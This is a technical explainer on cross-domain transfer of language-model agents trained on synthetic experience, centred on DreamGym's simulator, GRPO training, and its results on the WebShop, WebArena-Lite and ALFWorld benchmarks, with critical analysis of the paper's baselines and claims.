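# Cross-domain transfer of language-model agents trained on synthetic experience

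## What transfer between environments means and how it is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions in an environment. It reads a description of a web page, a room or a tool's output, chooses an action such as clicking a button, reads the result and chooses again. Developers can improve such an agent by letting it practise, but practice on real websites is slow and costly, and some mistakes there, such as deleting an item, are permanent. Many groups therefore train agents on synthetic experience, which is practice data with software-generated tasks, environment responses, or both. Often that software is a second language model that simulates the environment by predicting what the agent would see next. This is a simulator model, which papers also call an "experience model" or "world model".

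Cross-domain transfer occurs when an agent applies skills learned in one environment (the source) to a different one (the target). It matters because nobody can build a practice environment for every website and tool that an agent will meet. It also provides evidence about what the agent has learned. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained agents inside DreamGym, a framework built around a simulator model. They concluded from their transfer results that the agents had learned "domain-agnostic behavioral priors" rather than simply memorising the patterns of one kind of task. How far the results support that conclusion depends on which environments the agents moved between and which baseline they were compared with.

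### The agent loop, and two ways to train a policy

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop between agent and environment that most of this research uses. An attempt begins with an instruction in ordinary language. At each step the model receives the history so far, writes some reasoning and ends with an action. The environment, which may be a program, a website or a simulator model, carries out the action and returns an observation, which is added to the history. When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, the loop stops and the environment returns a reward between 0 and 1. The full sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. Researchers write the policy as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.

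Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a policy to imitate recorded demonstrations, which may come from people, scripted programs or stronger models. At every step of a demonstration, training raises the probability of the action that the demonstrator took. In reinforcement learning (RL) the policy makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The basic update follows the gradient

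$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ its reward, and $a_t$ and $s_t$ the action and the history at step $t$. SFT uses the same sum of log-probabilities, with the demonstrator's trajectories in place of the policy's own and a weight of one in place of the reward. The practical difference is large, because only RL shows the policy what follows from its own mistakes.

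Raw rewards make this update noisy. Most of the experiments on transfer use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the DeepSeekMath paper, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, apply it to whole trajectories. The policy makes $N$ attempts, and every action in attempt $i$ gets the same group-relative advantage:

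$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

Xi and colleagues use eight attempts per task. If two succeed (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success therefore has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes every action in the two successful attempts more likely, including pointless detours, and every action in the six failures less likely, including sensible ones. Over many groups of attempts, the effect on detours should average out.

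When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the share $q$ of successes. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives them as $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ for a failure. If seven of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets only 0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all attempts end the same way. The choice of standard deviation also matters a little, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it would change an advantage of 1.73 to 1.62.

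If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This is common on hard tasks. A policy that succeeds one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, since $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. Chen and colleagues cite such sparse rewards as one reason RL directly on difficult web tasks achieved so little in their experiments.

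### Three benchmarks

WebShop is the simplest of the three environments that recur in this research. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built it as an imitation online shop with 1.18 million products from amazon.com, and collected 12,087 shopping requests from crowd workers. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent starts on a search page, where it can only issue a query, such as `search[waterproof black and blue sneakers]`. It then opens a product from the list of results. The item page shows a title, a price and buttons for colours, sizes and further details, and a typical action there is `choose[black and blue]`. Choosing "Buy" ends the attempt.

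The reward is the fraction of the request's requirements that the purchase satisfies, counting each attribute, each option and the price limit as one requirement. A further factor lowers the reward if the agent bought the wrong type of product. The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so a pair that meets every requirement except the soft sole earns 3/4. The success rate includes only purchases with a reward of exactly 1, so this pair counts as a failure. The two measures can differ widely. The best agent that Yao and colleagues trained had an average score of 62.4 out of 100 and a success rate of 28.7%.

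WebArena is closer to ordinary office work. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and a shop's administration panel, along with a map and an offline Wikipedia. The agent usually reads a page as an accessibility tree, a text outline in which every element has a number. In a sample task from the agents' instructions, the user asks for the price of an HP fax machine. The observation contains a link with the machine's name, then `[1749] StaticText '$279.49'`, and further down `[1757] button 'Add to Cart'`. The correct action is `stop [$279.49]`, which submits the answer. To add the machine to the cart, the agent would instead issue `click [1757]`.

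For tasks that change a site, a program checks the result, regardless of the steps the agent took. In one task, the agent must post a question about whether one needs a car in New York. The program opens the latest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the right words.

Much of the training research uses WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena introduced in *VisualAgentBench* (2024). *VisualAgentBench* repaired 30 tasks by hand, mainly because their success conditions were implausible, and dropped tasks that span several websites. Chen and colleagues test on these 165 tasks and train on the other 647. Each test task counts for 0.6 percentage points, so a three-point lead amounts to five tasks.

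*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a three-dimensional household simulator into a text game with six types of chore. In an example from *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the agent has to put a pillow in an armchair, and the opening observation lists the furniture as "you see a armchair 1, a coffeetable 1" and so on. If the pillow is on a sofa, the agent's next command is `take pillow 1 from sofa 1`, and the game confirms the action in a single sentence. Other chores depend on an object's condition. If the task is to put a hot potato on the countertop, the agent must first heat it in the microwave, and putting a cold potato there counts as a failure. When a command does not work, the game replies "Nothing happens" without explaining why.

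All three environments give the agent a goal in plain English and show it only part of the world at a time. The agent has to look for things, remember what it has already checked, recover from dead ends and recognise when it is done. If training teaches an abstract, reusable skill, that skill presumably consists of habits like these. The environments also differ in many ways, though these differences are more superficial.

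| | WebShop | WebArena | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Free-text queries to one search engine | Search boxes, menus, links and several browser tabs | Walking to furniture and opening it |
| Reading | Simplified product pages | Long outlines of full web pages | A sentence or two per step |
| What the agent can change | The selected options and the purchase | Posts, orders, settings, code repositories | Where objects are, and whether they are hot, cold or clean |
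| Allowed commands | `search` and `choose` | About a dozen browser operations, such as `click`, `type` and `scroll` | About ten household verbs, such as `take`, `open` and `heat` |

By Liu and colleagues' measure, a WebShop state holds about twice as much information as an ALFWorld state, while ALFWorld's tasks take more planning. The last row of the table, the interface, causes a separate problem. An environment's interface is the format of its observations and the set and wording of its allowed actions. A policy trained on thousands of `choose[...]` actions can't use that command in an ALFWorld kitchen. A low score in the target environment can therefore mean that the skill did not transfer, or only that the agent kept using the wrong commands. Chen and colleagues make observations more similar across environments by replacing the raw page with an abstract text state, which is a short,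 cleaned-up description, but the commands still differ.

### Four kinds of generalisation

Papers use "generalisation" for at least four different things, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

The mildest form of transfer is to new tasks in the same environment, where the interface and rules stay the same and only the request changes. Gains can be very large. When Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. WebArena results need some caution because its 812 tasks come from just 241 templates, so a test task may well closely resemble one in the training set. Tasks from the same template can still differ in difficulty, though. For example, copying one named repository on GitLab takes a few clicks, while copying all of Facebook's repositories takes many repetitions.

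When an agent moves to a new website, the general activity stays the same but the layout and content change. Mind2Web, a collection of 2,000 tasks on 137 real sites, focuses on this kind of transfer, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Papers disagree about how to label such tests, so the label in a paper's abstract is a poor guide to how much the test environment differs from the training one. Liu and colleagues count a move from Amazon to eBay as in-domain. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trains agents in WebArena and classes VisualWebArena as out-of-distribution, although that benchmark extends WebArena and has the same kinds of shopping and forum sites.

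A new environment changes the observations, commands and rules together. Moving from WebShop to ALFWorld is a clear case. Moving from WebShop to WebArena also counts, although both involve shopping, because the agent has to replace two simple commands with a dozen browser operations and read much longer pages. Under Liu and colleagues' strict definition of cross-domain generalisation, no environment appears in both training and testing. If the policy gets no further training in the target environment, the test measures zero-shot transfer.

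Sim-to-real transfer is the move from a simulated environment to the real one, and the domain may stay the same. Yao and colleagues ran their WebShop agents on the live amazon.com and ebay.com, using a translator to convert the pages into WebShop's simplified format, and found performance similar to that in the simulator. Transfer was harder in ALFWorld, where the agent moved from a text game to a 3D environment that was also simulated. It completed 40% of tasks in familiar rooms and 35% in new ones in the text game, but only 19% and 10% in the 3D version. With perfect object recognition and movement, it completed 37% and 26%, which suggests that most of the loss came from seeing and moving rather than from deciding what to do.

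"Real" is relative in this literature. Chen and colleagues treat WebArena as the real environment, though its sites are copies. Their sim-to-real agents are trained further with RL in WebArena, using about 5,000 real steps, so those results are not zero-shot.

### Three yardsticks

Suppose a policy is trained in one environment and then, with no further training, completes 28% of the tasks in another. To tell whether the transfer worked, we have to compare that score with others, and there are three natural choices.

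Comparing the transferred policy with the base model, which is the same model before the training under study, shows whether training in the source helped at all. If the transferred policy scores lower, the result is negative transfer. Comparing it with a model given SFT on demonstrations from the target shows whether training elsewhere can replace those demonstrations. A model trained with RL in the target gives an idea of what direct practice would have achieved. The invented numbers below show how much the measured benefit of transfer depends on the choice of baseline.

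| Invented success rates | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 40% |
| SFT in the target | 25% | 30% |
| RL in the target | 60% | 70% |
| Transferred policy | 28% | 35% |

The transferred policy beats SFT in both targets, so a paper that compared it only with SFT could report two successes. In target A, transfer helped, but the policy gained only 18 points over the base model, compared with 50 for RL in the target. In target B, the policy scored below the base model, so training in the source did harm. SFT also scored below the base model in target B, which is unusual but can happen when the demonstrations are few or suit the model poorly.

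The main studies measure transfer against different baselines. Xi and colleagues compare with the base model and report average gains separately for the training environment and for the others. The main results of Chen and colleagues include SFT and RL in each target environment but no base model, and their case for transfer between web environments depends on beating SFT. The strength of that baseline varies by environment. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, SFT reached 32.9% in WebShop against 66.1% for GRPO with real interaction, so a policy could beat SFT there and still score only about half as high as GRPO. In ALFWorld the two were much closer, at 71.8% and 79.8%. On WebArena-Lite, SFT beat GRPO by two tasks, 7.3% to 6.1%. The training budgets also differed, with SFT using 20,000 recorded steps and GRPO 80,000 real ones.

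The base model can also be a poor reference point for detecting negative transfer if it scores near zero, because its score has almost no room to fall. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never succeeded in WebShop or in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, so Liu and colleagues gave it some preliminary training to make a drop in its score detectable.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

Most of the controlled transfer tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which scored low on web tasks. Every agent in the main comparison by Chen and colleagues completed less than 15% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite. The best agents did about as well on the full benchmark in 2023, when Zhou and colleagues measured 14.41% for GPT-4 and 78.24% for people.

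The best systems have since come close to the human figure. WebTactix, a system from February 2026 that runs on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, has the top score on Steel.dev's leaderboard of published results, at 74.3%. That figure leaves out 13 tasks. Much smaller models also do well if the software around them is good. A system built on a 32-billion-parameter model reached 56.3% in June 2026.

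Even these figures probably understate what current models can do, because the leading developers have moved on to other tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a revised edition of the benchmark, and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page lists scores of 90 to 97% on the latter, with a warning that different judges graded them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omits WebArena and reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, and 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of web research. A small model's 13% on WebArena-Lite is useful for comparing ways of training that model, but it is almost useless for judging the best agents of late 2026.

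## How DreamGym generates synthetic experience

DreamGym trains agents with a simulator model instead of the actual website, shop or household game. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues made this simulator by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also one of the agent models. A replay buffer stores past steps used by the simulator, and a task generator keeps adding harder tasks. The design is based on the premise that practice need not be realistic if it is varied and informative and actions have sensible consequences.

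### One simulated step

Once the agent has picked an action, DreamGym turns the current state and the action into a numerical vector and searches the replay buffer for the $k$ stored steps with the most similar vectors. The simulator reads these precedents, the task and the history of the attempt. It then writes a short explanation of what the action should lead to, and outputs the next state and a reward. With the symbols slightly changed to fit those used above, the formula is

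$$(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}) = \mathcal{M}_{\text{exp}}\left(z_t \,\middle|\, \{(s_i, a_i)\}_{i=0}^{t},\ \{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k},\ g\right)$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{\text{exp}}$ is the simulator, $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the states and actions so far, $d_j$ are the retrieved steps, $g$ is the task and $z_t$ is the written explanation. The simulator produces $z_t$ itself from the items to the right of the bar, and its prediction then builds on that explanation.

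In DreamGym, the reward is 1 at the last step of a successful attempt and 0 at every other step. An invalid action leads to a failure state with a reward of 0. The model that generates the pages also determines whether the agent succeeded, with no equivalent of WebArena's checking programs, so any error it makes about success directly affects the agent's training.

The replay buffer initially holds recorded steps from the real environment, and simulated steps join them during training. Adding simulated steps keeps the stored examples close to what the current agent does. It could also spread mistakes, because one simulated step can later serve as an example for generating another. Chen and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

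### The abstract text state

The simulator does not write web pages in HTML. In Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, which describes an RL system for WebArena, a single page of HTML can take up thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Most of them have nothing to do with the task. Here is an invented and much shortened example of one entry in a project's commit history, the list of saved changes to its code:

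```html
<li class="commit flex-row">
  <a class="row-message" href="/api/commit/a1c2e3f">Add API migration notes</a>
  <time datetime="2023-04-02T23:30:00Z">Apr 02, 2023</time>
</li>
```

In DreamGym's abstract text state, a message appears as `[1503] message:"Add API migration notes"`. Each element has a number, a type and a description, and the agent clicks an element by giving its number. Because the simulator only has to produce short lists of these elements, it can learn from a few thousand recorded attempts.

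When the agent moves to a real site, the pages have to be converted into the same format. Chen and colleagues do this with either fixed rules or a small fine-tuned model. Their conversion prompt for WebArena contains the user's request, the history and the page's accessibility tree, along with instructions to select the 3 to 10 most relevant elements, describe the progress so far and analyze what should happen next. The agent's own prompt has a slot for this reasoning.

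The converter therefore handles part of the agent's task, since many web tasks depend largely on picking out the right link on a crowded page. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025), which Chen and colleagues cite for the fine-tuned option, reports that explaining the relevant elements makes agents' decisions more accurate and reduces invalid and redundant actions. The method can help even closed-weight agents. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the agents they trained in the real WebArena read the same shortened pages. If those agents read full pages, some of DreamGym's lead there may come from the converter. A converter that works on two sites could also make a policy seem to transfer between them better than it does.

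### A simulated search through a commit history

In Chen and colleagues' published example, the agent has to find Jack's message for the first commit of April 2023. The simulator first invents an overview page for a code project. The page has a badge numbered 463 showing 1,980 total commits, a button that opens the change log, and a line that dates the latest commit by Jack Thompson to 2 April 2023, 11:30 pm. The agent then clicks the badge.

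In its written reasoning, the simulator treats this click as the intended action and outlines a list of commits that includes some from April 2023. It then generates a list with entries for 2, 3, 7 and 8 April, and the agent clicks 1144, the entry for 2 April. The simulator's reasoning for the next page specifies the author, time and message. It then generates a page of fictional commit details with the message "Add API migration notes", which gives the agent the information it needs to answer.

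The invented pages contain some slips. Two entries in the list share the number 1144, so it is unclear which one the agent clicked. The overview seems to date the project's latest commit to 2 April, although the list has later ones. That date could also refer to Jack's own latest commit. The agent can still practise the useful part, which is opening the history and choosing the earliest entry from the right month. This supports the premise that practice can be useful without being realistic. A task about the latest commit would be riskier, because the simulator would have two possible answers and no real project to check them against.

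### What "0 real data" leaves out

Chen and colleagues list 0 real transitions (single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and what followed) for agents trained only in DreamGym. This is true of the agent's own practice, but the simulator learned from recordings of the real environments. For WebShop, they trained it on 1,600 human demonstrations and another 2,000 trajectories from an oracle agent and random exploration. For ALFWorld, they used 3,200 expert demonstrations and 2,000 other trajectories. For WebArena, they used 4,800 trajectories, including successful attempts by some of the strongest agents on the public leaderboard.

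Chen and colleagues estimate about ten steps per trajectory, so this amounts to roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real transitions per environment. The SFT baseline used 20,000, and ordinary RL used 80,000. DreamGym relied on more recorded experience than SFT, but it may not need that much. With only 10,000 recorded transitions, the simulator still produced WebShop agents that succeeded more than half the time. Recordings also take fewer resources than live practice because developers can reuse them for every new agent.

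Chen and colleagues state that they kept WebShop's test tasks out of the simulator's training data. For WebArena, they do not say whether they removed the 165 test tasks from the leaderboard agents' trajectories. If they did not, the simulator may have learned what some of the test pages look like.

Before training the simulator, Chen and colleagues had a stronger language model write an explanation $z_t^*$ for every recorded transition. The simulator then learned to reproduce both the explanation and the next state:

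$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\psi(z_t^* \mid s_t, a_t, H_t, D_k) - \log P_\psi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z_t^*, H_t, D_k)\right]$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the simulator's weights, $H_t$ for the history and $D_k$ for the retrieved steps. The first term trains the simulator to explain what an action will lead to, and the second trains it to predict a state that fits the explanation. The recordings include rewards, but the loss has no separate term for them.

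The stronger model wrote its explanations with hindsight. For WebShop, the prompt included the whole trajectory and whether the attempt had succeeded. The model had to judge each action and plan how the environment should respond, including whether a page of search results should contain the target product. The simulator can therefore learn to return promising pages after good actions and unhelpful ones after bad actions. WebShop's own search engine returns the same results for a query regardless of which product the shopper wants. A simulator that responds to the quality of an action may give the agent clearer feedback, but it could also teach the agent to expect hints that real sites don't provide.

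### Choosing tasks to vary

The simulator model also writes new tasks by varying existing ones. To choose which to vary, Chen and colleagues look at how much the rewards differ between $n$ attempts at the same task:

$$V_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the mean. They call this "reward entropy", although the formula is the variance. With rewards of 0 and 1, it equals $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of successes.

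| Successes in 8 attempts | Mean reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

With four successes out of eight, every reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25, the highest possible value. With zero or eight successes, the rewards are all equal and the variance is zero. An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from groups with equal rewards, so the rule favours tasks the agent can learn from.

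PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the other RL algorithm in these experiments, estimates advantages with a second learned model instead of comparing attempts at the same task. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest grouping similar tasks when using PPO. The variance is then harder to interpret, because a mixture of trivial and hopeless tasks would score as highly as a set of moderately difficult ones.

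One sample task in the WebArena prompt is to list living-room furniture by descending price. Suggested variations include finding the three most expensive dining tables or discounted sofas under $500. Every variation must keep the same type of action, such as searching or filtering. A cap on the share of generated tasks keeps training close to the original set. The generator therefore gives the agent more varied practice within one environment but doesn't introduce it to others.

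### Results in the environment the agent practised for

The table below gives success rates in per cent. "Real" agents practised only in the real environment. Sim-to-real agents practised first in DreamGym, then had a short period of RL in the real environment.

| Environment and model | SFT | GRPO, real | GRPO, DreamGym | GRPO, sim-to-real | PPO, real | PPO, DreamGym | PPO, sim-to-real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
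| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0 | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-3B | 61.7 | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
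| WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| WebArena-Lite, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Chen and colleagues describe purely synthetic training as on par with real practice in WebShop and ALFWorld. That is fair for WebShop, where the DreamGym agents are 1.7 points behind on average and ahead in two of six comparisons, but generous for ALFWorld, where they are behind in all six, by an average of 5.6 points. The WebShop result is still impressive, because agents trained in the simulated shop got nearly all the benefit of practising in the benchmark itself and scored far above the SFT agents.

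On WebArena-Lite, DreamGym is ahead in every comparison, by 5.4 points on average. Chen and colleagues overstate this result in the paper's text, where they report success rates above 30% for all three models, while the table shows 9.1 to 14.5%. They probably meant the relative gain, since they write in the abstract that DreamGym beats all baselines *by* over 30%. That claim is correct, as the smallest relative gain is 37%, for Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, which scores 10.0% compared with 7.3% for the best baseline.

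The baselines on WebArena-Lite were weak, however. Chen and colleagues could run only four browsing sessions at once. Some attempts failed to execute properly, WebArena's checker misjudged others, and all of them stayed in the training data. These difficulties are part of the case for simulators, but RL in WebArena itself can work, although Chen and colleagues call DreamGym "the only viable approach" there. Using the same training and test tasks, Wei and colleagues first gave Llama-3.1-8B supervised training on 9,460 public trajectories, which brought it to 20.6%. RL in WebArena then raised it to 44.8%. Without any training, the model scored 8.5% in their set-up, close to the 9.1% and 10.9% it reached after training in DreamGym.

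The two studies used different prompts and page formats, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that an important baseline is missing. DreamGym benefits from thousands of recorded trajectories through its simulator, whereas the ordinary RL agents started without any. A more even comparison would give those agents SFT on the same recordings before they practice in the real environment.

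The sim-to-real variant provides stronger evidence for DreamGym. It uses 5,000 real transitions, or about 500 attempts, a sixteenth of what ordinary RL used. Training on them raised the purely synthetic agents' scores by an average of 7.7 points in WebShop and 7.0 in ALFWorld, but only 0.4 on WebArena-Lite. In WebShop and ALFWorld, the resulting agents beat those trained only in the real environment in nine of twelve comparisons, and the three losses were small. Chen and colleagues also report an improvement of over 40% compared with training from scratch in the real environment, but that is true only for WebArena-Lite. In the other two environments, the relative change ranges from a loss of 1.5% to a gain of 15%.

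### Which parts matter

To find out what each component contributes, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version of DreamGym | WebShop | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| Without the replay buffer | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| Without task generation | 57.3% | 7.3% |
| Without written reasoning | 55.8% | 7.3% |

Removing the simulator's reasoning hurt performance the most. In WebShop, the agent still performed far better than any SFT agent, so even a simulator that predicts pages without explaining them is useful there. On WebArena-Lite, success fell by almost half, but only from 22 tasks to 12, so chance could account for some of the difference. The two columns may also describe different models. The complete system's WebShop score matches that of Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO in the main results, while its WebArena-Lite score matches that of Llama-3.2-3B.

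Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate simulated steps from 100 trajectories. Removing the history made the simulator's pages less consistent with one another, and removing the reasoning made them less informative and more prone to errors. GPT-4o saw only the current state, the action and the predicted next state, so its ratings measure whether a page is plausible, not whether the real site would have produced it.

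### A lower bound on real improvement

Chen and colleagues support the design with a theorem about when an improvement in the simulator carries over to the real environment. Let $\pi$ be the policy before an update and $\pi'$ the policy after it. $J$ is the expected total reward in the real environment, with later rewards counting for less by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The theorem bounds the real improvement from below:

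$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \geq G - U - 2B$$

Here $G$ is the gain in the simulator, $U$ a deduction for the size of the update and $B$ a limit on the simulator's error:

$$G = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}(s,a)]}{1-\gamma}, \qquad U = \frac{4\gamma\,\delta\,V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad B = \frac{\varepsilon_R + 2\gamma\,\varepsilon_P V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The expectation in $G$ is the average advantage, measured in the simulator, of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits there. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and $V_{\max}$ is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. $\varepsilon_R$ is the simulator's largest error in the reward for any state and action. $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated probabilities of the next state. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

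The proof first bounds the error in the simulator's estimate of any single policy's performance. Small errors at each step add up to at most $B$ over an attempt. The estimate could be too high by $B$ for the new policy and too low by $B$ for the old one, which explains the factor of two. The other two terms come from a standard result on RL with small updates.

The theorem assumes that the real and simulated environments have the same states, actions and discount factor, and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that no update changes the policy by more than $\delta$ in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. PPO and GRPO discourage larger changes with a penalty but do not prevent them.

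The guarantee is very weak unless the simulator is almost perfect. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$, the rewards are exact and $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.01. The error term $2B$ is then $2 \times 180 \times 0.01 = 3.6$, although no attempt can earn more than 1. Setting $V_{\max}$ to 1 in the proof reduces the term to 0.36. The expected reward in the simulator would still have to rise by more than 0.36 before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the real environment.

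DreamGym's actual $\varepsilon_P$ is probably far larger than 0.01. Clicking on a commit in a real project opens a page with a particular message, which the simulator will rarely reproduce word for word. Total variation distance counts any difference between two states as a complete mismatch, even though Chen and colleagues argue that the simulator need not reproduce the original exactly. The abstract text state removes differences in layout, but the invented message still differs from the real one. Chen and colleagues say that both errors can be made very small, but they do not measure either.

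Other research suggests that the size of the errors depends on the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text-based simulators, cite an accuracy of about 99% per step for ALFWorld. In the same research, simulators of WebShop were still improving with 70,000 training trajectories, about twenty times as many as DreamGym used. Li and colleagues also describe predicted pages that closely resemble the real ones but omit the product the agent needs. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark of 400 test cases for simulator models, warn that invented facts and unnoticed changes of state corrupt the rewards. DreamGym's agents still did well in WebShop, which is much better evidence for the approach than the theorem is.

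The theorem compares an environment with a simulation of that same environment, and its error terms compare what happens after the same action in the same state. It would therefore not apply to transfer between environments, even if the simulator were perfect. A policy that has practised in a simulated WebShop and then enters ALFWorld meets different states and commands, so `choose[black and blue]` has no real outcome in a kitchen to compare with the simulated one. Chen and colleagues describe their work as mainly about single environments, and leave a universal simulator that could carry knowledge between them to future research. Their claim that agents acquire domain-agnostic skills therefore rests on a separate experiment, in which they tested policies in environments other than the ones the policies had practised for.

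## DreamGym's transfer test between shopping, general web and household tasks

Chen and colleagues trained one policy in DreamGym on WebShop tasks and another on WebArena tasks, then tested both in WebShop, WebArena and ALFWorld. In each environment, they compared the two policies with a model trained there by supervised fine-tuning. They mention no further training before the tests, so the transfer appears to be zero-shot.

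The WebShop policy beat SFT in WebArena, and the WebArena policy beat SFT in WebShop. Both did much worse in ALFWorld. Chen and colleagues show the scores only as bars without printed values, so the exact size of each lead is unknown. The other cells in the table below come from their main results and give ranges across the three models and, for DreamGym, both RL algorithms.

| Tested in | SFT in that environment | DreamGym policy, WebShop tasks | DreamGym policy, WebArena tasks |
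|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 32.0–35.1% | 58.1–68.3% | Above SFT |
| WebArena-Lite | 5.5–7.3% | Above SFT | 9.1–14.5% |
| ALFWorld | 61.7–71.8% | Large drop | Large drop |

The chart does not show which model was used. The labels on its vertical axis stop at 60%, which weakly suggests Llama-3.2-3B, because SFT in ALFWorld reached 61.7% with that model and 68.0% and 71.8% with the others.

Moving from WebShop to WebArena is a demanding test. In WebShop, the agent's prompt lists the actions currently allowed, and the agent picks one. WebArena's prompt describes 13 types of action, and the agent has to write the command itself with the right element number, such as `fill('237', 'example value')` to type into a form. Some WebArena tasks also require the agent to end with a message to the user, which it never has to do in WebShop.

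### An ambiguous caption

The chart's caption describes policies trained "with seed tasks from a different environment". Seed tasks are the existing tasks that DreamGym's task generator varies. The caption does not specify which simulator produced the pages.

The caption most naturally means that the WebShop policy trained on simulated WebShop pages and first encountered WebArena in the test. It could also mean that the policy trained on WebShop-style tasks inside the simulator built for WebArena. That simulator was trained on 4,800 WebArena trajectories, so the policy would already have seen simulated WebArena pages and used WebArena's commands. The experiment would then test new tasks in a familiar environment, which is the least demanding kind of transfer.

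Chen and colleagues write that the policy was "trained on WebShop" and "generalizes to WebArena", which favours the natural reading. They also describe each simulator as a model of its target domain. Still, it matters a great deal which reading is correct, and one more sentence about the set-up would have settled it.

### From transfer to abstraction

Chen and colleagues base their claim about domain-agnostic behaviour on the web results. They infer from these results that DreamGym "learns within an abstract meta-representation space".

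"Representation" can mean two things here. In Chen and colleagues' description of their method, the abstract space is the text format of the states, which reduces a page to a short list of elements. Agents learn in this space by design, so no experiment is needed to show that they do. "Representation" can also refer to abstract concepts the trained model may have formed itself, such as "narrow the search when there are too many results". A short input format could help a model form such concepts, but a model can also memorise patterns in short lists. Chen and colleagues did not examine the model's internal representations.

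The transfer results are evidence against pure memorisation, since a policy that had only memorised sequences of WebShop clicks would have nothing to apply on GitLab. But the policy may not have learned new abstractions either. Language models learn what search boxes, menus and forms are before agent training, and the WebShop policy may have kept that knowledge while gaining little from practice.

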